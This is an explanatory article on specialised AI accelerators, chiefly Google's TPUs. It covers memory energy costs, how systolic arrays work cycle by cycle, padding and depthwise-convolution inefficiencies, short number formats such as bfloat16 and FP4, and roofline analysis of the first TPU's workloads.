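# Specialised AI accelerators and the machine-learning workloads they make cheap

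## What AI accelerators are and where the cost of computing lies

An AI accelerator is a processor that works alongside a general-purpose processor and runs the arithmetic of neural networks for less money and energy. Google has used one kind, its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in its datacenters since 2015. Neuromorphic chips, another kind, compute with sparse signals, somewhat as nerve cells do. The case for both starts with the limits of general-purpose processors. Their efficiency has improved more slowly since the mid-2000s, and they use most of their energy to move numbers and manage instructions, leaving little for the calculation itself.

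### A layer as a matrix multiplication

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of artificial neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a learned number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often max(0, value), which turns negative sums into zero. The results, called the layer's activations, become the inputs of the next layer.

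For example, a layer might have two neurons and three inputs, 2, 1 and 3. The first neuron has the weights 1, 4 and −1, so its sum is 2×1 + 1×4 + 3×(−1) = 3. The second has the weights −2, 1 and 0, so its sum is −3. The nonlinear function leaves the 3 unchanged and turns the −3 into 0, so the activations are 3 and 0. Computing the two sums takes six multiplications, each followed by an addition to a running sum. Engineers call that pair of steps a multiply-accumulate, or MAC.

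Now suppose a second set of inputs (0, 1 and 2) arrives together with the first. With one row for each set of inputs and one column of weights for each neuron, the whole calculation is a single matrix multiplication, followed by the nonlinear function:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\4&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sets of inputs form a batch. The chip does twelve MACs but reads only six weights from memory, so it uses each weight twice. In general, a layer with n inputs and m neurons has n×m weights and needs n×m MACs for each set of inputs. For a batch of B sets, the chip reads the weights once and does B×n×m MACs with them. Real layers are much larger than this one. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, list six networks that represented 95% of the TPU's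 workload at Google in 2016. They had between 5 million and 100 million weights each, and one ran in batches of 200.

In training, developers repeatedly adjust a network's weights on data until its outputs are good. In serving, or inference, the weights stay fixed and the finished model answers users. Training almost always uses floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values. For serving, 8-bit integers are often accurate enough, and Jouppi and colleagues report that an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

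### The end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years chipmakers could make processors faster without making them hotter. Robert Dennard worked out the scaling rule behind this in 1974. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Halving the transistor's dimensions halves its capacitance, so if the voltage is halved too, each switch takes an eighth of the energy. Four times as many transistors then fit in the same area and each can switch twice as fast, so power per unit of area stays constant. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, describes the resulting gates as faster, cheaper and lower in energy at the same time.

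The rule depended on lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, but the voltage could not keep falling without making transistors unreliable. At a fixed voltage, halving a transistor's dimensions only halves the energy it uses per switch. Four times as many transistors then fit in the same area and draw twice the power at the same clock speed. As a result, a chip has room for more transistors than its power budget allows it to run at once, as Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016) describe in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era*. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon.

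Dennard scaling faded gradually, and accounts differ on when it ended. Jouppi and colleagues put the end in 2004, while Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, say it slowed markedly from 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012. The industry first responded by putting several processor cores on each chip, which speeds up a program only as far as its work can be split among them. If an eighth of the work has to run step by step, no number of cores will make the program more than eight times faster.

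As a result, ordinary processors improved much more slowly. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Dean (2019) reports that their performance doubled every 1.5 years between 1985 and 2003, but by the time of writing was expected to double only every 20 years. Horowitz (2014) had already argued, in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)*, that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on computing, and that further progress would need specialised engines.

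### Where the energy goes

The case for specialised engines rests on energy measurements that Horowitz presented for 45-nanometre chips. Adding two 8-bit integers takes about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but a conventional processor must also fetch and decode an instruction, read the two numbers from memory and store the result. In the talk *ML*, Jouppi (2024), one of the TPU's chief designers, uses Horowitz's data to argue that control logic, registers and on-chip memory take most of the energy when a conventional processor multiplies matrices.

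The same pattern appears on very simple processors. In *Reducing Instruction-Fetch Energy in RISC-V for Embedded AI Processing* (2026), a small processor ran LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network. Instruction memory used 40.2% of the energy, the arithmetic unit 18% and data memory 16.6%. Large processors have further overheads because they predict which way a program will branch and start executing instructions before the prediction is confirmed. Hennessy and Patterson report that an Intel Core i7 discarded 19% of its instructions on average across a set of standard benchmarks.

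Reading data costs more still. Pedram and colleagues, a group that includes Horowitz, give these energies for 16-bit numbers at 45 nanometres:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Multiple of one addition |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.18 | 1 |
| Multiplication | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Access to a 16-word register file | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| Access to on-chip memory, 4,000 words | 8 | 44 |
| Access to on-chip memory, 32,000 words | 11 | 61 |
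| Access to DRAM (main memory, off the chip) | 640 | 3,556 |

On these numbers, a MAC uses 0.8 picojoules, so a single DRAM access uses as much energy as 800 MACs. This limits what specialisation can achieve. Pedram and colleagues estimate that memory takes well over half the power of an ordinary computer system, so cutting the energy used by arithmetic to almost nothing, without reducing memory traffic, would less than double the system's efficiency. Accelerators do reach gains of 10 to 1,000 times, but only on computations that leave the DRAM idle almost all the time.

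The energy of a memory access depends largely on how far the data travels. To first order, it grows with the square root of the memory's size, because signals in a larger memory travel along longer wires. Designers therefore arrange memory in a hierarchy. Registers, at the top, are tiny memories next to the arithmetic units. The next level is on-chip memory (SRAM), which is fast but takes up a lot of the chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in the same package, and ordinary DRAM modules are further away. Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPU, has 128 MB of on-chip memory according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), and 192 GB of HBM that delivers 7.37 terabytes a second according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The HBM holds 1,500 times as much as the on-chip memory, so most of a big model has to be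 stored there. The chip's efficiency depends on how often it has to read from HBM.

Matrix multiplication suits such a hierarchy unusually well. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes 2n³ additions and multiplications on only 3n² numbers, so each number can in principle be reused many times. A naive program rereads the whole second matrix for each row of the result, which takes about n³ reads. A better program splits the matrices into b×b blocks small enough to stay on the chip, and does as much work as it can with one block before fetching another. Pedram and colleagues give the number of DRAM accesses for this method as 2n³/b + 2n². With n = 4,096 and b = 256, that is about 570 million accesses, 120 times fewer than the naive program's 69 billion, for the same arithmetic.

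Horowitz's figures are now more than a decade old, and newer manufacturing has made reuse of this kind more important. Jouppi remarks that since 2014 the energy needed for arithmetic has fallen to about a third, while the energy needed to access on-chip memory has stayed about the same. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, find the same pattern for main memory. Between the 45- and 7-nanometre generations, the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 picojoules, while that of a 64-bit DRAM access stayed at about 1,300, so the ratio between them rose from roughly 350 to nearly 1,000. This somewhat overstates the penalty, since each access fetches two 32-bit numbers. HBM narrows the gap but doesn't close it, at 250 to 450 picojoules per access. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives similar estimates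 of about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit floating-point operation and 5 picojoules for each bit read from DRAM. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as computing with it, and even sending that number across the chip takes about 60 times as much.

### From general to specialised chips

Neural networks suit specialised hardware for reasons that Dean sets out. They tolerate low-precision numbers. Most of them combine a small handful of operations, chiefly matrix multiplication. And they have no need of the machinery that makes ordinary programs run fast on a modern processor, such as branch prediction and deep layers of cache (memory that automatically keeps copies of recently used data). A designer can leave that machinery out and spend the space on arithmetic and memory. How much to leave out is a matter of choice, and the main kinds of chip fall roughly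 along a line:

- The CPU, or general-purpose processor, runs any program at all. Its caches alone often take about half its energy, by Hennessy and Patterson's estimate.
- The GPU began as a graphics chip and has many cores that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. Current GPUs also contain tensor cores, which are units for multiplying small matrices, as Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, describe, so the difference between a GPU and a TPU is smaller than it used to be.
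- The TPU does most of its work in large grids of MAC units, or systolic arrays, in which numbers pass from neighbour to neighbour so that one memory read serves many MACs. Software decides what its on-chip memory holds.
- The neuromorphic chip puts memory and computation side by side in many small cores, which work mainly when a signal, or spike, arrives. Xu and colleagues expect it to save energy where activity is sparse, and to lose the advantage as spikes become frequent.
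- The single-model chip has the structure of one network, and in the extreme case its weights, fixed in the circuits. Almost all the overhead disappears, and so does the chance of running anything else.

The neuromorphic chip is hard to place on this line. It is programmable, and in that sense more general than a single-model chip, but it suits a different style of network from the one that GPUs and TPUs run well. It saves little when a network keeps every unit busy.

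### What "cheap" means

Chipmakers advertise peak speed, the number of operations a chip would complete each second if every arithmetic unit were busy on every cycle. Buyers care more about performance divided by total cost of ownership, which covers the price of the machine and the power it draws over its life. Google decided to build the TPU after projecting in 2013 that speech-recognition networks would double its datacenters' computing demand if users searched by voice for three minutes a day. It aimed for ten times better cost-performance than existing hardware. A chip makes a workload cheap when each useful result, such as a translated sentence, a search ranking or a completed training run, takes little money and energy.

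Google does not publish what it pays for chips, so Jouppi and colleagues use performance per watt as a stand-in for performance per dollar. That is reasonable because power and cost of ownership are correlated, but performance per watt depends on conditions such as the response-time limit. When Google's developers required one network to answer within 7 milliseconds in 99% of cases, the CPU and GPU in the comparison reached only 42% and 37% of the throughput they could reach without the limit. Xu and colleagues add that performance per watt also depends on batch size and numerical precision, and they want energy figures to cover the whole machine.

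An accelerator's measured performance per watt can change by more than a factor of two depending on how much of the machine is counted. The first TPU delivered 34 times the performance per watt of a contemporary CPU server when the host computer it plugs into was included, and 83 times when the host was left out. Google used the second figure to justify building its own chip. That figure is right for a company adding TPUs to servers it already runs, while the first is right for someone buying the whole server.

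## How a TPU multiplies matrices

### The first TPU

From 2006, Google's engineers discussed putting GPUs, reprogrammable chips or custom chips in the company's datacenters. They repeatedly decided against it because the few programs that could use special hardware ran almost for free on servers with spare capacity. That changed in 2013, when Google projected that voice search would require its datacenters to double, which spare capacity could not cover. Google started an urgent project to build a chip for serving and bought ordinary GPUs for training. The TPU was running in its datacenters 15 months later, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) recount in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*.

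The schedule explains much of the design. The team put the TPU on a card that plugs into an existing server, and had the server send it instructions so that the chip did not need circuits to fetch its own. They left out support for skipping multiplications by zero, along with most energy-saving features. When running one image network at 10% of full load, the chip still drew 88% of its full-load power.

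The team also had to decide how specialised to make the chip. Jouppi at first proposed a hardwired unit for convolutions, the main operation in image recognition, but dropped the idea within a day because convolutions came in too many sizes. The team instead built a chip that multiplies matrices of any kind. A few years later, image recognition was only a small part of the work. Jouppi thinks giving up the last 10–20% of optimisation was better than building a chip that would be obsolete after a year.

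The TPU holds inputs in a 24 MB on-chip memory called the Unified Buffer and reads weights from 8 GB of DRAM beside the chip. The matrix unit multiplies the two, a row of accumulators collects the sums, and another unit applies the nonlinear function and writes the activations back to the Unified Buffer for the next layer. About a dozen instructions control these steps, and five of them carry out nearly all the work. Buffers take up 37% of the chip's area, arithmetic 30%, connections to the outside 10% and control 2%. Control takes up far more of a CPU or GPU. The TPU had 25 times as many MAC units as Nvidia's K80, a GPU that Google was using at the time, and was at most half the size of the Intel processor in the same servers.

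### The systolic array, cycle by cycle

The matrix unit is a systolic array, a 1970s design that had been largely neglected in mainstream computing. Each cell in the grid stores one weight. Every clock cycle, it takes an input from the cell on its left and a running sum from the cell above, multiplies the input by its weight, and adds the product to the sum. It then passes the sum down and the input to the right. Each row of the grid corresponds to one of a layer's inputs, and each column to one of its neurons.

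The small layer from the previous section, with a third neuron added whose weights are 2, 0 and 1, makes a 2×3 by 3×3 product:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&2\\4&1&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-3&7\\2&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the calculation starts, the nine weights move into a 3×3 grid, arranged as in the second matrix. The first set of inputs then enters from the left. The 2 enters the top row in cycle 1, the 1 enters the middle row in cycle 2, and the 3 enters the bottom row in cycle 3. The second set follows one cycle behind.

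In cycle 1, the top cell of the first column computes 2×1 = 2 and passes the result down. In cycle 2, the middle cell adds 1×4, which makes 6. In cycle 3, the bottom cell adds 3×(−1), and the finished sum, 3, leaves the grid. Each input must arrive one cycle after the one above it, because the running sum takes a cycle to move down each row. Meanwhile, the input 2 has moved right, and the second column does the same work a cycle later. The table shows how each sum builds up.

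| Cycle | Cells working | Running sums, first set of inputs | Running sums, second set of inputs | Finished sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | column 1: 2 | | |
| 2 | 3 | column 1: 6; column 2: −4 | column 1: 0 | |
| 3 | 5 | column 1: 3; column 2: −3; column 3: 4 | column 1: 4; column 2: 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | column 2: −3; column 3: 4 | column 1: 2; column 2: 1; column 3: 0 | −3 and 2 |
| 5 | 3 | column 3: 7 | column 2: 1; column 3: 0 | 7 and 1 |
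| 6 | 1 | | column 3: 2 | 2 |

The work moves across the grid as a diagonal wave. The nine cells could have done 54 MACs in six cycles but did only 18, because the wave takes time to build up and die away. Each further set of inputs adds only one cycle, so 100 sets would take 104 cycles and keep the grid 96% busy. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of How To Scale Your Model, an online guide to running large models on TPUs, explains that the next multiplication can follow directly behind the last, with new inputs and weights entering without another start-up gap.

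The grid saves energy by accessing memory less often. Eighteen MACs have 36 operands, but the grid reads only six inputs and nine weights, and it writes the running sums to memory only when they are complete. The wider the grid, the more MACs each input serves. In his 2025 talk *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi says a 256×256 array uses each number it fetches more than 100 times, which cuts the energy overhead of each computation more than tenfold. The wires are also short, because numbers travel only between neighbouring cells.

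The first TPU's array is 256 cells on each side, or 65,536 MAC units. Each unit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, and the chip runs at 700 million cycles a second, so its peak is 65,536 × 2 × 700 million, or about 92 trillion operations a second. In each cycle, 256 inputs enter the array and 256 sums leave it. If each unit instead read its two operands from memory, the memory would have to supply 131,072 operands per cycle.

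Loading a new set of weights takes 256 cycles, so the array has room for a second set, which it can load while it computes with the first. Multiplying a batch of B inputs takes B cycles, so if B is less than 256, the array sits idle until the second set finishes loading.

Attention, the step in which a language model compares each word of a text with the others, multiplies two matrices of activations. Both are specific to one text, so a batch cannot share the matrix loaded in the array. Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2021) profiled the language model BERT on a TPU v3 in *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators*. Layers with fixed weights reached 65% and 75% of peak speed, and attention was less efficient.

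### Tiles and padding

Few layers are exactly 256×256. The software cuts a larger weight matrix into tiles the size of the array, and where the matrix ends partway through a tile, the remaining cells do no useful work. Jouppi and colleagues give the example of a 600×600 matrix from one of Google's networks, and compare the TPU's array with a hypothetical one twice as wide. Padding follows from their figures:

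| | 256×256 array | 512×512 array |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles needed | 3×3 = 9 | 2×2 = 4 |
| Time per tile | 2 microseconds | 8 microseconds |
| Total time | 18 microseconds | 32 microseconds |
| Cells in all the tiles | 589,824 | 1,048,576 |
| Cells that hold one of the 360,000 weights | 61% | 34% |
| Wasted | 39% | 66% |

The larger array has four times as many arithmetic units but takes almost twice as long, because each of its tiles holds four times as many numbers, including padding, and the chip has to fetch them all from the same slow DRAM. When Jouppi and colleagues modelled Google's six main networks, average performance fell slightly with the larger array.

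The losses also come in steps. A 512×512 matrix fills four 256×256 tiles, but a matrix with one more row and column needs nine, wasting 55% of the cells. Smaller arrays waste less. On 128×128 tiles, the 600×600 matrix wastes 12%. But Zhang and colleagues point out that large arrays need less area and power for each operation, so designers have to weigh those savings against a greater risk of wasted cells.

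Google's training chips from TPU v2 to v5p use several 128×128 arrays each, while the sixth-generation Trillium and Ironwood went back to 256×256. A matrix must be larger to fill several arrays working together, so *How To Scale Your Model* recommends dimensions above 128 times the number of arrays, or 512 for each core of a TPU v4 or v5p. The matrices in large language models are well above this size. One of the guide's examples, a 16,384×4,096 weight matrix, divides into exactly 1,024 tiles of 256×256. Small networks and networks with narrow layers waste some of the arrays' capacity on padding.

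### Depthwise convolutions

A convolution layer slides small filters over an image. The image has many channels, which begin as colours and in later layers stand for features such as edges. In an ordinary convolution every output channel combines all the input channels, so a 3×3 filter on 128 channels adds up 9 × 128 products for each output value. The TPU handles this well by assigning input channels to the rows of the array and output channels to the columns, and by treating each position in the image as another set of inputs in a batch. Layers with few channels can leave part of the array unused. One of the six networks in Google's 2016 workload had layers with so few channels that only about half the cells held useful weights in the cycles when the array was working.

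Depthwise convolutions are much worse. Designers adopted them to save arithmetic. Each depthwise filter processes only one channel, and a separate 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels. For C channels and a K×K filter, this reduces the number of MACs at each image position from C²K² to C(C + K²). With 128 channels and 3×3 filters, the number falls from 147,456 to 17,536, a factor of 8.4, with only a slight loss of accuracy. EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks, uses depthwise convolutions heavily.

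A depthwise sum has only nine terms, though, and each column of a 128×128 array adds 128. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the usual arrangements can fill at most 9 of the 128 positions. On a TPU v3, they found that depthwise convolutions made up 5% of the operations in the largest EfficientNet they profiled, but 65.3% of its running time. Ordinary convolutions, including 1×1 ones, made up 94.7% of the operations and 34.2% of the time, so an operation in a depthwise layer took about 36 times as long as one in an ordinary layer. The whole network ran at 14.8% of the chip's peak.

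An earlier Google paper from the same year explains why counting operations is such a poor guide to speed. Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for Fast Model Families on Datacenter Accelerators*, write the time a network takes as

$$\text{Latency}=\frac{W}{C_{\text{ideal}}\times E}$$

where W is the number of operations, C_ideal is the fastest rate that the chip's arithmetic and memory allow, and E is the fraction of that rate the chip really reaches. A depthwise convolution makes W smaller, but E falls because the array is nearly empty. C_ideal often falls too. By their formulas, an ordinary 3×3 convolution on a 56×56 image with 128 channels moves about 950,000 numbers to or from memory, and the depthwise version about 1.6 million, because the chip also writes out and rereads the result of the intermediate step. It does an eighth of the arithmetic with 1.7 times the memory traffic.

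Li and colleagues then changed the network to suit the chip. They used an automated search to design the network and to choose where to merge a depthwise convolution with a neighbouring 1×1 convolution into one ordinary convolution. The merged convolution takes more operations but often less time, depending on the size of the layer. They also added an operation that trades image resolution for channels, which helps to fill the array. The resulting networks, EfficientNet-X, were up to twice as fast as EfficientNet on a TPU v3 and on an Nvidia V100 GPU, with similar accuracy. The speedup on the GPU suggests that the problem affects matrix hardware generally, not just the TPU.

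Zhang and colleagues kept the networks fixed and searched for better chip designs. In simulation, a chip with smaller arrays, designed for the EfficientNet family, delivered 6.4 times the performance per watt of a TPU v3 on those networks. The average gain was 3.7 times for chips tuned to a single network and 2.4 times when one chip had to serve several kinds. A company that already owns thousands of TPUs will find it far easier to change its networks than to replace its chips.

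### Short number formats

The chip area and energy the array needs also depend on how many digits its numbers have. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so halving the number of digits cuts the work to about a quarter. The first TPU used 8-bit integers, which can represent 256 evenly spaced values. To run a trained model on it, developers multiply each weight by a scale factor and round it to the nearest of these values. Compared with 16-bit floating point, 8-bit integers give a sixfold saving in multiplication and a larger one in addition, for which Jouppi and colleagues cite 13 times less energy and 38 times less area. The first TPU ran at half speed if either the weights or the activations had 16 bits, and at a quarter of its speed if both did.

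Training needs floating point, which stores a number as a sign, a fraction and an exponent (a power of two that sets the scale). More exponent bits give a wider range of sizes, and more fraction bits give finer steps between numbers.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 (the older 16-bit standard) | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
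| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP8, two common layouts | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | 448 or 57,344 | 0.125 or 0.25 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

bfloat16 began as a way to save storage. Google's software was training in FP32 and keeping only the first 16 bits of each number, which preserves the sign, the whole exponent and seven bits of fraction. When Jouppi's team designed TPU v2, they saw that they could feed these short numbers to the multipliers, keep every bit of the product and add up in FP32, and get the same results as the existing software. A model could then train on a CPU, GPU or TPU with matching results. The multiplier shrinks as well. Counting the leading 1, which the formats leave out because it is always there, bfloat16 needs 8×8 = 64 one-bit products, FP16 needs 121 and FP32 needs 576.

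bfloat16 is the coarser of the two 16-bit formats. It stores 2.7 as 2.703, while FP16 stores it as 2.699. But training produces numbers of very different sizes, above all the gradients, which tell the software how much to change each weight. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) notes that gradients typically spread over a wider range than weights or activations. A gradient of 0.00000001 is too small for FP16, which turns it into zero, so that weight learns nothing from it. bfloat16 keeps it to within half a percent. *Representation range needs for 16-bit neural network training* (2021) found that training in FP16 used the format's entire range, down to the tiniest values, which some processors handle slowly. In *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), networks trained in bfloat16 without the retuning that FP16 can require. Neural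 networks put up with imprecise numbers much better than with missing ones, and later short formats have mostly kept bfloat16's generous share of exponent bits.

FP4 has only eight values, apart from the sign: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Models could not train on those alone, so software groups the numbers into small blocks and gives each block its own scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the scale is 0.005 and the block can hold 0, 0.0025, 0.005 and so on up to 0.03. A value of 0.001 in that block rounds to zero.

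Short number formats also cut memory traffic. A model with 100 billion weights takes 200 GB in bfloat16, slightly more than Ironwood's 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory, but 50 GB in FP4.

### Which format a headline speed uses

Because a chip runs short formats faster, its peak speed means little without the format. The first TPU's 92 trillion operations a second were 8-bit integer operations, and its successor's 46 trillion were in bfloat16, so the apparent halving was a change of format and of purpose. The figures for later chips come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* and, for the eighth generation, from Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*:

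| Chip | Year | bfloat16 (trillions a second) | FP8 (trillions a second) | FP4 (trillions a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | | |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | | |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | | |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 459 | |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | |
| TPU 8t | 2026 | | | 12,600 |
| TPU 8i | 2026 | | | 10,100 |

Google's claim of a hundredfold gain from TPU v2 to Ironwood compares v2 using bfloat16 with Ironwood using FP8. The gain is fiftyfold when both chips use bfloat16, according to the same paper.

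Ironwood and TPU 8t, the new training chip, also need to be compared in the same number format. Vahdat writes in Google's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, that a full installation of 9,600 TPU 8t chips reaches 121 exaflops (121 million trillion operations a second) and nearly three times the performance of the previous generation, but does not name a format in the text. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) identifies that figure as FP4, while Ironwood's 42.5 exaflops are in FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix units. If they mean double the FP8 speed, TPU 8t would reach about 60 exaflops in FP8, roughly 1.4 times Ironwood.

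Published sources disagree about the number format in which TPU 8i, the serving chip, reaches 10.1 petaflops (10,100 trillion operations a second). Gupta and Mugazambi give this speed for FP4. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports 11.6 exaflops in FP8 for an installation of 1,152 chips, or also 10.1 petaflops a chip. One of the formats is probably mislabelled, unless the chip is no faster in FP4 than in FP8.

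### What does not tolerate FP4

A chip's peak FP4 speed applies only to computations that can use FP4, and many training computations cannot. Most published evidence concerns NVFP4, Nvidia's version of the format, so it may not carry over exactly to TPUs. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a recipe that uses FP4 for most of the large multiplications by weights and keeps nearly everything else in bfloat16 or FP32. The parts kept in higher precision include the tables that turn words into numbers, the final output layer, normalisation (which rescales activations between layers) and the nonlinear functions. The master copy of the weights and the accumulated gradients stay in FP32 because a single training step changes a weight by a tiny fraction of its value, and rounding to FP4 would erase the change.

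Some multiplications by weights also fail in FP4. In the same experiments, training broke down when the last few layers of the network used it. For a model with 12 billion weights, the researchers kept 16% of these layers in bfloat16, though their tests suggested that fewer would have been enough.

Attention uses two matrix multiplications. The first multiplies two matrices, called queries and keys, to score how relevant each word is to each other word. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the second multiplies these by a third matrix, the values. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) computes the first product in FP4 but keeps the second, and the matching steps of the gradient calculation, in bfloat16. Rounding the second product to FP4 caused much larger errors and saved little extra computation.

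Nvidia also keeps parts of its own models in higher precision. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), training in NVFP4 stayed stable over as many as 25 trillion tokens (pieces of text) with the last 15% of the network in higher precision. The models combine attention with Mamba layers, an alternative that processes text in sequence. In one type of Mamba layer, FP4 turned up to 40% of the values into zero, so Nvidia runs those layers in FP8.

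It is still unsettled how many layers a model needs to keep in higher precision. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared recipes on models with 8 and 30 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens, and found that some high-precision layers were necessary to recover full accuracy. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on about 4.5 trillion tokens in FP4, without keeping the first or last layers in higher precision. However, this model is smaller, and its developers used bfloat16 for the rest of its training, which may have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

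Serving needs less numerical precision than training because the weights no longer change. Even so, SemiAnalysis, an analysts' newsletter, reports that models served in FP4 on Nvidia GPUs lose some quality compared with FP8.

Peak speed figures leave out the time that all these exceptions take. Nvidia's GB300 has three times the peak speed in FP4 as in FP8, but switching from bfloat16 to NVFP4 made end-to-end training of Dory1.0-4B only about 20% faster. The switch also didn't reduce the model's size in memory during training, because the working copy of the weights stayed in bfloat16.

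## Memory bandwidth and which networks keep the chip busy

A systolic array reaches its peak speed only if weights and activations arrive as fast as it can multiply them. The first TPU could do 92 trillion operations a second, but its off-chip DRAM delivered only 34 GB of weights a second. The chip ran at 93% of its peak on one convolutional network, but at 10 to 13% on the fully connected networks that made up most of its work at Google. A simple formula from scientific computing predicts most of this difference.

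### The roofline model

The number of operations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory is its operational intensity. Multiplying the intensity by the memory bandwidth gives the fastest rate at which the memory can keep the program supplied. The chip cannot exceed that rate, and it cannot exceed its own peak either, so

$$\text{Attainable rate}=\min(\text{peak rate},\ \text{memory bandwidth}\times\text{operational intensity})$$

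On a graph with intensity along the bottom and speed up the side, this gives a line that slopes upwards until it meets a flat top. Engineers call this the roofline model because of its shape, and they call the corner the ridge point. A program to the left of the ridge point is memory-bound, so extra arithmetic units would not speed it up, while one to the right is compute-bound and would not benefit from extra bandwidth. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* plots this chart for programs running on TPUs and GPUs, so developers can see which limit applies.

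Jouppi and colleagues counted only the bytes of weights when calculating intensity for the first TPU, because activations stayed in on-chip memory. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron uses every input, a batch of B sets of inputs uses each weight B times. With 8-bit weights, the intensity is therefore B MACs per byte.

The TPU's peak of 92 trillion operations a second is 46 trillion MACs a second, since each MAC counts as two operations. Dividing by the memory bandwidth of 34 billion bytes a second puts the ridge point at about 1,350 MACs per byte. The array's timing gives the same number. The DRAM takes 1.9 microseconds, or about 1,350 clock cycles, to deliver one 256×256 tile of weights (65,536 bytes). With a batch of 200, the array computes for 200 cycles, one for each set of inputs, and then sits idle for the next 1,150.

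For a fully connected network with a batch of 200, the model predicts 34 billion × 200 × 2 = 13.6 trillion operations a second, and Google measured 12.3 trillion.

### Six networks on one chip

The 2017 study covered six networks, two of each of three kinds. Fully connected networks accounted for 61% of the TPUs' work in July 2016. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a state from each step to the next, accounted for 29%, and convolutional networks for 5%. The limits in this table follow from the formula, and the measured speeds come from the study.

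| Network | Batch | MACs per weight byte | Roofline limit (trillion operations a second) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A | 200 | 200 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Fully connected B | 168 | 168 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Recurrent A | 64 | 64 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Recurrent B | 96 | 96 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Convolutional A | 8 | 2,888 | 92 | 86.0 |
| Convolutional B | 32 | 1,750 | 92 | 14.1 |

Convolutional networks do so much work per byte because they apply the same filter at every position in an image. Network A's 2,888 MACs per byte is 8 × 361, and a Go board has 361 points. One of the two convolutional networks came from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and it is probably Network A. Each weight is used in 361 MACs for a single input, so even a batch of 8 is enough to pass the ridge.

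Recurrent networks also reuse their weights, from one step of the sequence to the next, but the first TPU could not benefit from this. Each step needs the result of the previous one, and the two networks had 34 and 52 million weights, while the chip could hold only a few tiles of weights at a time. By the time the next step began, the weights from the start of the network had left the chip, and the DRAM had to deliver them again. The chip could therefore reuse weights only across the inputs in a batch, and the recurrent networks had small batches. Network B was slower still because the DRAM also had to deliver the padding around its 600×600 matrices.

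Convolutional B reached only 15% of peak, although its average intensity over the whole network is above the ridge. The average is misleading because the network ends with four fully connected layers that have an intensity of just 32, and the array spent about 35% of all its cycles waiting for their weights. In another 23% of cycles, steps had to wait for the results of earlier ones. Jouppi and colleagues suggest combining four batches of 32 into one batch of 128 for the fully connected layers. They doubted that the network's developers would bother, since it already ran more than 70 times as fast as on a CPU.

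In 2016, chip researchers were mostly studying convolutional networks, the kind that suffers least from slow memory. That year's main computer-architecture conference had nine papers on neural-network accelerators. All nine dealt with convolutional networks, and only two mentioned any other kind.

### Response time and the comparison with the CPU and GPU

The study compared the TPU with two other chips that Google had in the same datacenters in 2015, an 18-core Intel Haswell server processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU. Both had more memory bandwidth than the TPU, at 51 and 160 GB a second, but far less arithmetic capacity, which put their ridge points at 13 and 9 MACs per byte. All six networks were well above those points, so by the roofline model both chips should have run close to their peaks. They mostly fell well short because they had to answer users quickly.

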